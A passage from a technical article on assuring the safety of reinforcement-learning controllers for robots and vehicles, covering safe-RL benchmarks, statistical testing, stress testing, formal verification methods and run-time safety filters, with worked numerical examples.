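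The 2019 results, averaged over 18 tasks with three runs each, are now mainly of historical interest. PPO and TRPO are standard training algorithms with no safety limit, and the table gives every figure relative to PPO's.

| Method | Return | Final policy's cost above the limit | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
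| TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods ended close to the limit, but their cost rate over training was still about a quarter of PPO's. CPO did much worse at meeting the limit than it had in 2017. This surprised Ray and colleagues, one of whom had helped invent CPO.

Safety-Gymnasium, which Imrie and colleagues used to simulate their vehicle, is a later version of these tasks. *SB-TRPO* (2025) explains that costs in Safety-Gymnasium can come from touching or moving hazards, leaving a safe area or exceeding a speed limit, and that their scale depends on the task. A cost of 25 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of harm.

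Tomilin and colleagues provide the most detailed recent evidence. They trained seven safe-RL methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with 500 million steps in each run. P3O and FOCOPS most often earned the highest reward within the safety limit, and they ended within it on 71% and 83% of tasks, respectively. PPO with a Lagrangian penalty ended within the limit on 96% of tasks but earned less reward.

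They also measured how far four of the methods exceeded the limit during training. P3O learned fastest on average, and it exceeded the limit by the most on seven of the eight easiest tasks. On one of them, in which a humanoid robot must run without exceeding a set speed, P3O's average excess over all of training was larger than the limit itself. Three of the four methods broke the limit during training on that task, but all four met it at the end, so a table of final results would have shown no difference in safety between them.

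Even these figures may understate the danger. Tomilin and colleagues calculate the excess from evaluations of the policy at intervals during training, and *CAPSULE* (2026), which reports far fewer violations than competing methods, also counts them in separate evaluation episodes. Such evaluations can miss harm caused by random exploratory actions. *CSPO* (2026) measures how often training exceeds the limit, but only after the first 30% of the training budget. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that violations became much rarer late in training, so a count that skips the start may omit many of them. A safety case needs the number of unsafe events from the first training step on, including those that occur during exploration.

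Some researchers also run a safety filter during training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that this can greatly reduce or eliminate violations on Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

### Learning on real machines

Ray and colleagues expected training to move from simulators to the real world, because simulators would not reproduce people and complex systems well enough. Tomilin and colleagues instead work on much faster simulators. Running their 500 million steps on real robots would take 46 days of continuous movement for their simplest robot and 289 days for their four-legged one. Training on hardware needs either methods that learn from much less data or a policy that has already learned most of the task in simulation.

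The starting policy affects safety as well as speed. In one of Tomilin and colleagues' experiments, training had no safety limit for the first half of the steps and had one for the second half. On a task where a robot arm must reach past hazards, every method except FOCOPS still exceeded the limit at the end. Developers who plan to finish training on hardware should therefore impose the limit in the simulator too, instead of relying on the last phase to remove unsafe behavior.

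Berkenkamp and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a real quadrotor, a small drone with four propellers. An algorithm adjusted the controller's parameters, trying only settings that a statistical model predicted to be safe with high probability. The resulting controller suits only one task, and the drone has to return to its starting position between trials. Adjusting these parameters is also a much smaller problem than training a neural network with thousands of weights.

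The Lagrangian method has a variant for this setting, SACLag, which reuses old experience and so needs less new data. Tomilin and colleagues trace it to a 2020 paper on learning to walk in the real world. As in the original method, the penalty rises only while the robot exceeds its limit, so the robot must do some harm before the method responds. That may be tolerable if the harm is a fall onto a mat, but developers also need physical protection: a fenced area, reduced motor power, no valuable cargo and a person with a stop button. These measures are easier to defend in a safety case than a claim that the controller will act safely, because engineers can test them before training begins.

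### Should learning continue in service?

The main argument for a ban is that test evidence applies only to the version of the policy that was tested. If the delivery vehicle's true collision rate is 6%, its developers need about 300 test missions for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below SR3's 10% limit. A fleet that runs 100 missions a day would take three days to collect them, so a policy that updated itself every night would always change before there was enough evidence. Pooling missions from successive versions helps only if each update is very small, as Schulman and colleagues' bound implies.

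Exploration adds a direct risk. If a vehicle tried a random wheel command on one step in 1,000, about 8% of its 89-step missions would include at least one such command. If vehicles in a fleet share what they learn, a bad update would also reach all of them at once.

The argument against a ban is that the risk from a frozen policy does not stay constant. If worn wheels raised the collision rate steadily from 6% to 12% over a year, the vehicle would breach SR3 after eight months even though its network had not changed. New floors, heavier goods and busier corridors could have the same effect. A controller that adjusted to these changes might be safer than a frozen one.

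Drift also undermines the methods meant to make learning safe, so their guarantees are weakest when conditions change and adaptation is most useful. Berkenkamp and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the way the machine responds to its controls stays the same. After a wheel wears down, earlier measurements may no longer be accurate, and a model trained on them may make wrong predictions with high confidence.

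For most controllers, a better response to drift is to record data in service, retrain in a simulator or on a test site, verify the new version and install it with learning turned off. This is somewhat slower, and Ribeiro and colleagues' proposal would make it expensive for the most critical controllers, but the exploration does not involve the public. Learning in service is easier to justify if conditions change faster than a team can retest and the controller adjusts only a few settings within ranges already tested.

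To apply Bragg and Habli's argument for adaptive systems to a particular controller, developers would have to add at least the following to its safety case:

- a limit on how far the policy may move from the last verified version before it needs new test missions, with a justification for that limit;
- the conditions in which the controller may explore, such as an empty corridor at low speed, and evidence that it can recover from any action it is allowed to try there;
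- a stored copy of the last verified policy, a rule for returning to it, and tests of the switch while the machine is moving (the old policy may itself be unsafe if the machine has changed, so stopping must also be an option);
- a check that the machine still behaves as the learning method assumes, and a rule for discarding old data when it doesn't;
- a count of every unsafe event in service, including those that exploration caused, and a number at which learning stops.

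## What can be tested or proved about a trained policy?

Tests of a frozen policy can estimate how often it fails or reveal a particular failure. A proof covers every run from a stated set of starting points, but so far only for systems much smaller than those that can be tested.

### Random trials

Testers run the frozen policy on many missions with randomly drawn conditions and count the failures. If the true failure rate is $p$ per mission, the chance of $n$ missions without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

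$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{gives}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 missions without a failure, developers can claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. A fleet that runs 100 missions a day could still have a collision every ten days at that rate. To show fewer than one collision a year, the developers would need about 110,000 collision-free missions.

One failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to about $6.3/n$. Developers should fix $n$ before they start. Suppose they plan 3,000 missions, see one collision and add 1,740 more, because one collision in 4,740 missions also gives a bound of 1 in 1,000. A policy that fails on exactly 1 mission in 1,000 would pass this procedure 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the developers change the policy after the collision, the mission count restarts at zero.

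The same statistics apply to a required minimum. The delivery vehicle arrived on 60.8% of the 500 random missions that Imrie and colleagues ran for verification. This gives a 95% lower bound of about 57%, which is below the 60% minimum in SR1.

These bounds assume that the trials are independent, testers recognise every failure, and the random conditions match those in service. Even then, an average can hide a rare danger such as the oil spill, so testers need a separate set of trials for each known dangerous condition.

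Testing does not depend on the size of the network, because testers only need to run it. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes sampling methods that treat a learned controller as a black box and extend to several machines at once. Gao and colleagues counted the failures of six driving models in photorealistic simulators, which are far too complex for current proofs.

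### Searching for failures

Random trials rarely produce rare failures, so testers also look for them deliberately. In adaptive stress testing, a second learning program controls the environment instead of the machine. It might choose the sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) defines the problem as

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t) \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_t \in E,$$

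where the actions $a$ now belong to the environment and $E$ is the set of failures. The program looks for the most probable run that ends in a failure, as follows:

1. Reset the simulator to a starting state.
2. Choose a disturbance for the next step, and let the frozen policy respond to it.
3. Read from the simulator how likely that disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred.
4. Reward likely disturbances and failures, update the search program and repeat.

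For example, a collision that needs five independent disturbances, each with a probability of 0.1, has a probability of 1 in 100,000. The search should rank it above a collision that needs a single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 10 million.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applies the method to a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system to find the most likely ways for two aircraft to come dangerously close. An extension looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which would help developers compare a retrained policy with the old one. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) applies the method to a controller by disturbing its camera images.

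A search that finds no failures proves little, because the search program may have learned badly. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, note that a program rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to choose only those and never reach a failure. Their own search found ways for a car to fail in pedestrian scenarios where other RL searches found none.

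A search that finds failures can also mislead. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that adaptive stress testing tends to rediscover the same types of failure and to find accidents that no driver could avoid. They got more varied failures by building knowledge of driving into the search. The failure rate can also be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure. If a million different runs lead to a collision and each has a probability of 1 in 100 million, the collision rate is 1%.

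Searching for violations needs only a simulator, so it can handle systems too large for a proof, and it can be very fast. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition for tools that verify neural-network controllers. Three of the tools each took under seven seconds to find a violation in an aircraft model with 12 state variables. JuliaReach's developers found theirs by starting every variable at its highest permitted value. Because simulators make rounding errors, the developers of another tool, CORA, recalculated each failing run with guaranteed error bounds before reporting it.

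If a search finds no failures in a policy, testers can make that result more informative by planting known faults in copies of the policy and reporting how many the search finds.

### Proving a single decision

Developers can prove a property of one decision for infinitely many inputs. They specify a region of sensor readings and a set of forbidden outputs, and a verifier determines whether any reading in the region produces a forbidden output. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, where the policy must not choose "forward" for any reading within the sensor's noise.

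Many networks are made of ReLU neurons, which output $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$. If $z$ can be anywhere from −1 to 1, a verifier can bound the output between the straight lines $0$ and $(z+1)/2$. These lines are easy to carry through the rest of the network, but the gap between them adds error. The verifier can remove this error by treating $z \le 0$ and $z \ge 0$ as separate cases, in which the output is exactly 0 or $z$, respectively. Each split doubles the number of cases, so 40 such neurons could require about a trillion cases.

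Verifiers split a problem into smaller cases only where the bounds are too loose. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that can process tens of thousands of cases at a time on a graphics processor. Marzari and colleagues call checks on single decisions the most mature kind of RL verification, and list tools for convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks.

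The method is well suited to checking that a policy takes no forbidden action, as Ribeiro and colleagues propose. The developers have to describe the region of inputs carefully. If they only set a range for each of the delivery vehicle's 48 readings, the region would include combinations that no real arrangement of objects could produce, and the verifier might report a violation that can never occur. The proof also covers only one decision at a time.

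### Following every run at once

Closed-loop reachability analysis covers whole runs. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, calculates a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats this for each time step. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, no run from the starting set can reach an unsafe state within the period analysed.

A simple example is a machine whose state is a single number $x$, such as its distance from a line it should follow. Its next state is $1.2x + u$, where $u$ is the command. If $u = 0$, any deviation grows by 20% per step. The policy is $u = -0.7x$, so the next state is $0.5x$ and the deviation halves at each step. For $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, the true range of next states is $[-0.5, 0.5]$.

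A program that bounds $x$ and $u$ separately gets a much wider range. It calculates that $1.2x$ lies in $[-1.2, 1.2]$ and $u$ in $[-0.7, 0.7]$, which add to $[-1.9, 1.9]$. This range contains every true next state, but it also allows impossible combinations such as $x = 1$ with $u = 0.7$. The error compounds with each step. After five steps, the program's range is about ±25 and the true range is about ±0.03, so the program cannot rule out a crash even though the policy is safe.

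Splitting the starting range reduces the error. Bounding each of 20 pieces of width 0.1 separately gives $[-0.57, 0.57]$ overall. But splitting each variable of a 12-variable machine into 20 pieces would make about 4 quadrillion boxes.

A better way is to keep $u$ as a formula in $x$. A neural network will not equal $-0.7x$ exactly, but a verifier might prove that

$$-0.7x - 0.05 \;\le\; u \;\le\; -0.7x + 0.05.$$

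The next state is then within 0.05 of $0.5x$, so it lies in $[-0.55, 0.55]$, and after five steps the range is about ±0.13. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early methods, which passed bounds on the network to a separate tool for the machine, often had large errors.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) combine these ideas in CLIPPER, a program presented in *Closing the Loop*. It first calculates a separate box of states for each step, which is fast but loses the relation between steps. Where that is too imprecise, it carries formulas across the steps and splits the ranges that matter most. They stress that an inconclusive result does not mean the system is unsafe. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reduces the work by also calculating backwards from a target set to the states that lead to it.

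The competition gives a good picture of what is possible. Its 2026 edition had 12 benchmark systems, none with a network of more than 1,000 neurons. The largest system with a completed safety proof was a quadrotor with 12 state variables, controlled by a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the quadrotor's altitude reaches the target range within five seconds of flight. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and split the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could complete the proof only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six variables.

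Smaller systems can be harder to verify. A spacecraft-docking system with an RL-trained controller has only four state variables, but no tool has proved that it obeys its speed limit for 40 seconds from every state in the original starting set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the limit's nonlinear formula, which allows higher speeds further from the target. Another difficulty is that the highest starting speed at the position nearest the target is 98% of the limit, so a slight overestimate of the speed makes the proof fail. JuliaReach completed the proof when its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

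The way developers train a policy also affects whether they can verify it. In a navigation benchmark, a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in six seconds. Researchers trained one controller with ordinary RL and a second with a method that uses whole sets of nearby states instead of single states. The verification tool CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the first controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. Another tool, JuliaReach, could verify only the second. Developers who want a proof should therefore plan for it before training.

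### Certificates for unlimited time

Reachability analysis covers a fixed number of steps, while a certificate is a function whose properties guarantee something about runs of any length. Together, the machine and its policy define a single rule $g$ that takes the current state $x$ to the next state $g(x)$.

A Lyapunov function $V$ shows that the machine settles at a target state. $V$ must be zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and every step from another state $x$ to the next state $g(x)$ must lower it, so that $V(g(x)) < V(x)$. Berkenkamp and colleagues used this kind of function to keep exploration within a safe region.

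Developers usually check the conditions only inside a box. The guarantee then covers only a region $V(x) \le c$ that lies entirely inside the box, because a run that starts elsewhere in the box might leave it.

A barrier certificate $B$ shows that the machine never enters an unsafe set. With starting states $X_0$ and unsafe states $U$, the conditions are

$$B(x) \le 0 \text{ on } X_0, \qquad B(x) > 0 \text{ on } U, \qquad B(x) \le 0 \text{ implies } B(g(x)) \le 0.$$

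Every run starts where $B$ is at most zero, and no step can take it to where $B$ is positive. In the one-variable example, if the machine starts in $[-1, 1]$ and any state beyond ±1.5 is unsafe, then $B(x) = x^2 - 1$ is a valid certificate, because each step reduces $x^2$ to a quarter of its value. Barrier functions can also correct a policy's actions at run time, but here the policy acts alone and the barrier serves only as evidence of safety.

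For complicated systems, developers often train a second neural network to act as $V$ or $B$. This network may meet the conditions at every training point and break them in between. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* therefore treats a learned certificate as carrying no guarantee until a separate check succeeds. A common procedure is this:

1. Train the certificate on sampled states until the conditions hold at those states.
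2. Use a verifier to search the whole region for a state that breaks a condition.
3. If the verifier finds one, add it to the training data and train again.
4. Stop when the verifier proves that no such state exists.

Suppose $V(x) = x^2$ and $g(x) = 0.5x$. The verifier has to prove that $0.25x^2 - x^2 < 0$. If it bounds the two terms separately on an interval $[a, b]$ of positive values, its upper bound is $0.25b^2 - a^2$, which is negative only if $b < 2a$. Ten such intervals can cover 0.001 to 1, but no finite number of them reaches 0, where both terms are zero. Li and colleagues handle this with a small tolerance around the target.

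*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) handles the area near the target differently, for a controller that holds an iron ball in the air with a magnet. The dReal solver confirmed the Lyapunov conditions over the region outside a small neighbourhood of the target. Inside that neighbourhood, a standard calculation on a linear approximation of the system showed that the ball settles.

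Researchers are also trying to shorten the procedure. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) train on sets of states instead of points, so that a training error of zero is itself a proof. If the error never reaches zero, or the usual loop never ends, the policy may still be safe, but the developers have no proof.

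The largest certified systems are a network of 13,659 oscillators and a traffic network with 1,000 states, both reported in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026). The method requires monotone dynamics, which means that a larger state now never leads to a smaller one later. In a monotone traffic network, for example, extra cars now never lead to fewer cars later. The method also requires that every state larger than an unsafe state be unsafe. The verifier then needs to check only the boundary of the safe region. Steering a vehicle around an obstacle does not meet the second requirement, because positions just before and just past the obstacle can both be safe.

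Without such a structure, the computation needed rises rapidly with the number of state variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) introduces a faster verifier and tests it on six simulated systems, but notes that proofs can still become intractable. Marzari and colleagues conclude that certificates shift the verification burden without removing it.

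### Probabilities in an abstract model

SR3 permits some collisions, so a proof that none can happen would be stronger than necessary and probably impossible. In probabilistic model checking, developers instead group the machine's states into a limited number of abstract states, estimate the probability of moving from each one to the others, and have a program calculate the probability of a collision.

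Suppose the delivery vehicle is either clear of the obstacle or near it. At each step from "clear", it stays clear with probability 0.88, comes near with probability 0.10 and arrives with probability 0.02. From "near", it collides with probability 0.02 and otherwise becomes clear again. If $c$ and $m$ are the probabilities of an eventual collision from "clear" and "near", then

$$c = 0.88c + 0.10m, \qquad m = 0.02 + 0.98c.$$

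The solution is $c \approx 0.091$, which meets SR3's limit of 0.1, and $m \approx 0.109$, which does not.

Errors in the estimated probabilities can change the result. If the 0.02 came from 20 collisions in 1,000 visits to "near", its 95% upper bound is about 0.029. With that value, $c$ rises to about 0.127 and the vehicle fails SR3. A safety case should therefore report the result for the worst probabilities consistent with the data as well as for the best estimates.

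The grouping can also be wrong. "Near" does not include speed, so the model assigns the same 2% risk to a vehicle heading quickly towards the obstacle and one moving slowly past it. The model's overall collision rate may be about right while its rate for fast approaches is far too low, and more data will not correct this. Adding speed to the abstract state would help but would make the model larger. Developers can test the grouping by comparing the model's predictions with new runs, separately for fast and slow approaches.

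Imrie and colleagues estimated their model from 5,000 simulated missions and checked it with PRISM, a standard model-checking program. They reduced the vehicle's 48 readings to four variables: mission status, remaining energy, and the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones. They advise developers to assess whether such a model still captures the system's important features.

Developers can estimate the overall collision rate about as well by counting collisions in simulated missions as by estimating a model from those missions. But they can use the model to answer other questions, such as how the risk changes when every mission starts near the obstacle, or which sequence of states most often ends in a collision.

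More detailed requirements need larger models. To check SR2, the model must track how many steps the vehicle has spent in unsafe zones. A counter from 0 to 20, plus a value for "exceeded", makes the model 22 times larger. Marzari and colleagues warn that adding memory for complex requirements can increase the model's size exponentially and make checking intractable for large systems or long runs.

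### Checking a simpler policy

If a network is too complicated to verify, developers can extract a simpler policy from it. They might train a decision tree to copy the network's actions, using DAgger to collect the actions the network would take in the states the tree reaches.

Each branch of the tree gives a fixed command for a box of states, so the verifier no longer needs to approximate the policy. In the one-variable example, a branch might give $u = -0.5$ for every $x$ from 0.5 to 1. The next state then lies in exactly $[0.1, 0.7]$. With the network, it would lie between 0.25 and 0.5, so the largest remaining deviation is 0.7 with the tree and 0.5 with the network.

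Any proof is about the tree, so the developers have to install the tree, not the network, for the proof to apply. Even if the two agree on 99% of steps, and disagreements are independent from step to step, they will differ at least once in about 92% of 250-step missions.

### What a safety case could state

These are examples of the sentence that each method could justify, if its assumptions hold and the check succeeds:

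| Method | Sentence for the safety case |
|---|---|
| Random trials | With 95% confidence, this version of the policy collides on fewer than 1 in 1,000 missions drawn from the stated test conditions. |
| Search for failures | A search of 50,000 simulated runs found nine of ten planted faults and no other collisions. |
| Proof of single decisions | For every set of readings in the stated region, the policy never commands full speed ahead. |
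| Closed-loop reachability | In the stated model, every run from the starting set avoids the unsafe states for five seconds. |
| Lyapunov function | In the stated model, every run from the certified region settles at the target. |
| Barrier certificate | In the stated model, no run from the starting set ever enters the unsafe set. |
| Probabilistic model checking | In the abstract model, the collision probability is below 10% for all transition probabilities consistent with the data. |
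| Extracted policy | The sentence for whichever method the developers used, applied to the simpler policy they installed. |

### The model and the property

All the proofs about whole runs concern a model of the machine and a property that somebody wrote down. In one competition benchmark, the result depended on the model. A pendulum starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175 radians and must be between 0 and 1 radian throughout the second half of a one-second run. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified this, but the fourth tool, immrax, found a run that violated it. The results are consistent because immrax lets the network update its command continuously, while the benchmark holds each command for 0.05 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues, who advance the pendulum in fixed time steps, also list the requirement as false. The network is the same in every case, so only tests of the real system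 could establish which result applies to that system.

A proof guarantees only the property it states. The quadrotor's requirement covers altitude alone, so the proof would still hold if the drone drifted sideways into a wall. Similarly, the delivery vehicle could have a proof that it never touches the obstacle and still drive everywhere in reverse.

Developers can make a proof less dependent on exact values by covering a range of models. In the one-variable example, suppose the coefficient could be anything from 1.0 to 1.4 instead of exactly 1.2. The next state then lies in $[-0.7, 0.7]$, and the deviation still shrinks at every step. If the true coefficient were 1.8, the next state would be $1.1x$ and the machine would drift away from the line, even though the proof for 1.2 is correct.

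The safety case then needs evidence from the real machine that its coefficient lies between 1.0 and 1.4. Engineers can record real runs and check whether each new state falls within the set that the model allows. If any state falls outside the set, the model is wrong, and the developers have to widen it and repeat the proof. As with random trials, 3,000 independent observations without an exception show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 would fall outside under the same conditions.

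Random trials on the real machine do not require a model, but they are slow and can cause damage. At five minutes per mission, 3,000 missions take 250 hours.

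## What does a run-time safety filter add to the argument?

Developers who cannot show by proof or testing that a policy is safe can instead limit what it does. A safety filter is a separate run-time component that checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that are unsafe. If the filter works no matter what the policy proposes, the safety case can rest on the filter, which may be simple enough to verify.

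In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an undertrained RL driving policy averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions in four traffic scenarios without a filter, and none with one. The experiment covered five 30-second runs per scenario, or ten minutes of driving in total, which is too little to reveal much about rare failures.

### Switching to a backup controller

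The Simplex architecture pairs the policy with a simple backup controller that engineers trust. At each time step:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts the state that this action would lead to.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from that state.
4. If it could, the machine carries out the policy's action. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

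In symbols, with $b$ for the backup controller and $S_{\text{safe}}$ for the states from which it can keep the machine safe,

$$a = \begin{cases} \pi(s) & \text{if the predicted next state is in } S_{\text{safe}} \\ b(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$S_{\text{safe}}$ excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet, such as a car one metre from a wall at full speed. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, distinguish two ways to check whether a state is in the set. Engineers can work out the set in advance, or the monitor can simulate the backup controller at each step. For a simulated pendulum, their monitor simulated up to 100 steps ahead.

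Take a car that drives at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes slow it by 5 m/s², and they start to work 0.2 s after the command. The distance it needs to stop is

$$d = 0.2v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 5} = 2 + 10 = 12 \text{ m},$$

so the filter must act when the obstacle is 12 m away. Suppose the range-finder shows 12 m when the true distance is 11 m. The car covers 2 m before the brakes work, has 9 m left to stop in, and hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{100 - 2 \times 5 \times 9} \approx 3.2$ m/s.

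If the range-finder's error never exceeds 1 m, the filter can restore the guarantee by acting at a measured distance of 13 m. The margin has to cover the largest error, so an average error of 1 m would not justify it. Other assumptions need margins too. On a wet road that reduces braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 14.5 m to stop. If the monitor checks only every 0.1 s, the car can travel another metre between checks. With all three allowances, the filter must act at 16.5 m, and it will sometimes stop a car that was in no danger.

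### Shields built from a specification

A stopping distance is enough for one obstacle, but some safety rules concern the order and timing of actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, generate a filter, which they call a shield, from such rules. Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. The inlet valve adds 1–2 litres per second when open, users draw off 0–1 litres per second, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The method works as follows:

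1. The developers write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. A program translates them into an automaton, a finite set of states that tracks whether a run has broken a rule.
2. The developers write an abstraction, a coarse model that allows everything the real tank could do.
3. The program combines the two into a game. The environment chooses how the water level changes, and the controller chooses the valve setting. The tank's game has 602 states.
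4. The program finds the winning region, the states from which the controller can obey the rules forever whatever the environment does.
5. In service, the shield permits only actions that keep the game in that region.

The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds and could add 6 litres, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank. A rule that checked only the current level would not account for this inflow.

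The shield can give the policy a list of permitted actions or correct the policy's choice afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rules and blocks an action only if a violation could follow in the abstraction. Both results depend on the abstraction. If the real inflow reached 3 litres per second, the shield could open the valve at 93 litres and the tank would overflow at 100.

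Shields suit requirements that depend on past behaviour, such as SR2. A shield for the delivery vehicle could count the vehicle's steps in unsafe zones and make it leave while it still had enough of its 20 steps to get out. Developers would first have to build a finite abstraction of the vehicle's movement, which is much harder than modelling a water tank.

### Making the smallest correction

Simplex replaces the policy's action entirely. A barrier-based filter changes it as little as possible. It uses a function $h$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region, and it solves

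$$\min_a \lVert a - a_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes. The constraint lets the machine approach the edge, but more slowly the closer it gets. The constant $\alpha$ sets how late the machine may leave its slowing down. Unlike a barrier certificate, this filter works with whatever policy the developers install.

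Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, treat a robot as a point whose velocity $v$ the controller sets directly. The smallest correction then has a formula, so the robot's computer needs no search:

$$v_{\text{safe}} = v_{\text{policy}} + \frac{\max(0,\, -\alpha h - \nabla h \cdot v_{\text{policy}})}{\lVert \nabla h \rVert^2}\, \nabla h.$$

Let $h$ be the distance to an obstacle, currently 2 m, and let $\alpha = 1$ per second. The robot may then approach at no more than $\alpha h = 2$ m/s. If the policy commands 3 m/s towards the obstacle and 1 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

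The car in the braking example cannot set its speed directly. With $\alpha = 1$, the same filter would allow it to travel at 10 m/s when it was 10 m from the obstacle, although it needs 12 m to stop. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the car must begin to slow at 20 m and never has to brake harder than 5 m/s². *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar error in policies trained through a barrier filter that ignored the acceleration limit of a simple simulated machine. With $\alpha = 0.5$, 99.95% of runs were safe, and with $\alpha = 3$, none were. A better barrier for the car would include the stopping distance, for example $h = d - 0.2v - v^2/10$.

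### How the safety case changes

A filter changes what the developers have to show. For the car, with the margins for a wet road, the argument might look like this:

```
Goal G1: The car never hits a stationary obstacle, whatever the policy commands
 |   Context C1:    speeds up to 10 m/s, on wet or dry roads
 |   Assumption A1: every obstacle first appears more than 16.5 m away
 |
 Strategy S1: Argue over the filter and everything it relies on
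   |
   +- Goal G2: The filter brakes at or before the calculated distance
   |     Solution Sn1: code verification, and tests with worst-case commands
   |
   +- Goal G3: The model is right (braking at least 4 m/s2, delay at most 0.2 s)
   |     Solution Sn2: braking tests with worn brakes on wet roads
   |
   +- Goal G4: The measured distance is never more than 1 m too long
   |     Solution Sn3: sensor tests across the operational domain
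   |
   +- Goal G5: The backup controller stops the car, and the stopped car is safe
   |     (undeveloped)
   |
   +- Goal G6: No output or fault of the policy can bypass or delay the filter
         Solution Sn4: separate computer, fault-injection tests
```

None of these goals mentions the neural network. Developers could therefore retrain the policy and keep this argument.

G5 contains two claims, that the transition to a fail-safe state is safe and that the state itself is safe. These are easy to merge, but Bragg and Habli give them separate goals in their safety argument. Both are needed, since a car that brakes perfectly may still stop on a railway crossing.

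Aviation has a standard practice for this arrangement, ASTM F3269. A safety monitor tracks a complex function that developers cannot fully verify, and a switch passes control to a recovery function before the aircraft leaves predefined limits. Developers must assure the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to the level that the application requires, but the complex function does not have to reach that level by itself.

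A safety argument that relies on a run-time filter needs the filter to be easier to verify than the policy. Zhang and colleagues' filter for a humanoid robot is itself a neural network, trained with a learned estimate of future harm, and they state that it has no formal guarantee. A safety case that used this filter would have to rely on test results to support the filter, as it would for a policy.

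Installing a filter doesn't show that it works, either. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested barrier filters that rely on a learned model of the machine. The filters kept a balancing cart and a simulated quadrotor safe, but on two simulated walking and running robots they never enforced the speed limit during training. Testers can expose a fault like this by replacing the policy with a program that commands the most dangerous action.

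### Does the policy still need assurance?

If G1 to G6 were true and A1 held everywhere, we would not need to show that the policy itself avoids stationary obstacles. In practice, there are several reasons to examine the policy anyway.

One weakness of a run-time filter is that it often uses the same sensors as the policy. If a laser range-finder misses a glass door, the policy drives towards the door and the filter does not intervene. Yang and colleagues say that noisy estimates of a real robot's state hinder run-time filters, and they use theirs only in training. On Zhang and colleagues' real humanoid, the laser scanned ten times a second while the controller issued 50 commands a second, so some commands relied on data nearly 0.1 s old. A car at 10 m/s would travel a metre in that time. The humanoid hardware trials were demonstrations, with no safety statistics.

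The filter also cannot help once no safe action exists. If a pedestrian steps out 8 m ahead of the car, the car still hits them at about 6.3 m/s under full braking. At 5 m/s, it would have needed 3.5 m to stop. The policy chose the speed, so it affected whether the filter could prevent the collision. Developers could add a speed limit to the filter for places where people may step out, but they would have to identify those places first.

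Zhang and colleagues simulated a humanoid that had to walk without entering a region representing a person. The share of safe runs, out of 4,096, was 80.37% without a filter and 99.95% with one, leaving two unsafe runs. When a push disturbed the robot at the start of each run, the filter raised the safe share from 21.53% to 85.45%, so about one run in seven was still unsafe. Nobody knows how many of those unsafe runs any controller could have prevented. The filter is designed to minimize harm when a violation can't be avoided, and after strong pushes the robot fell away from the protected region.

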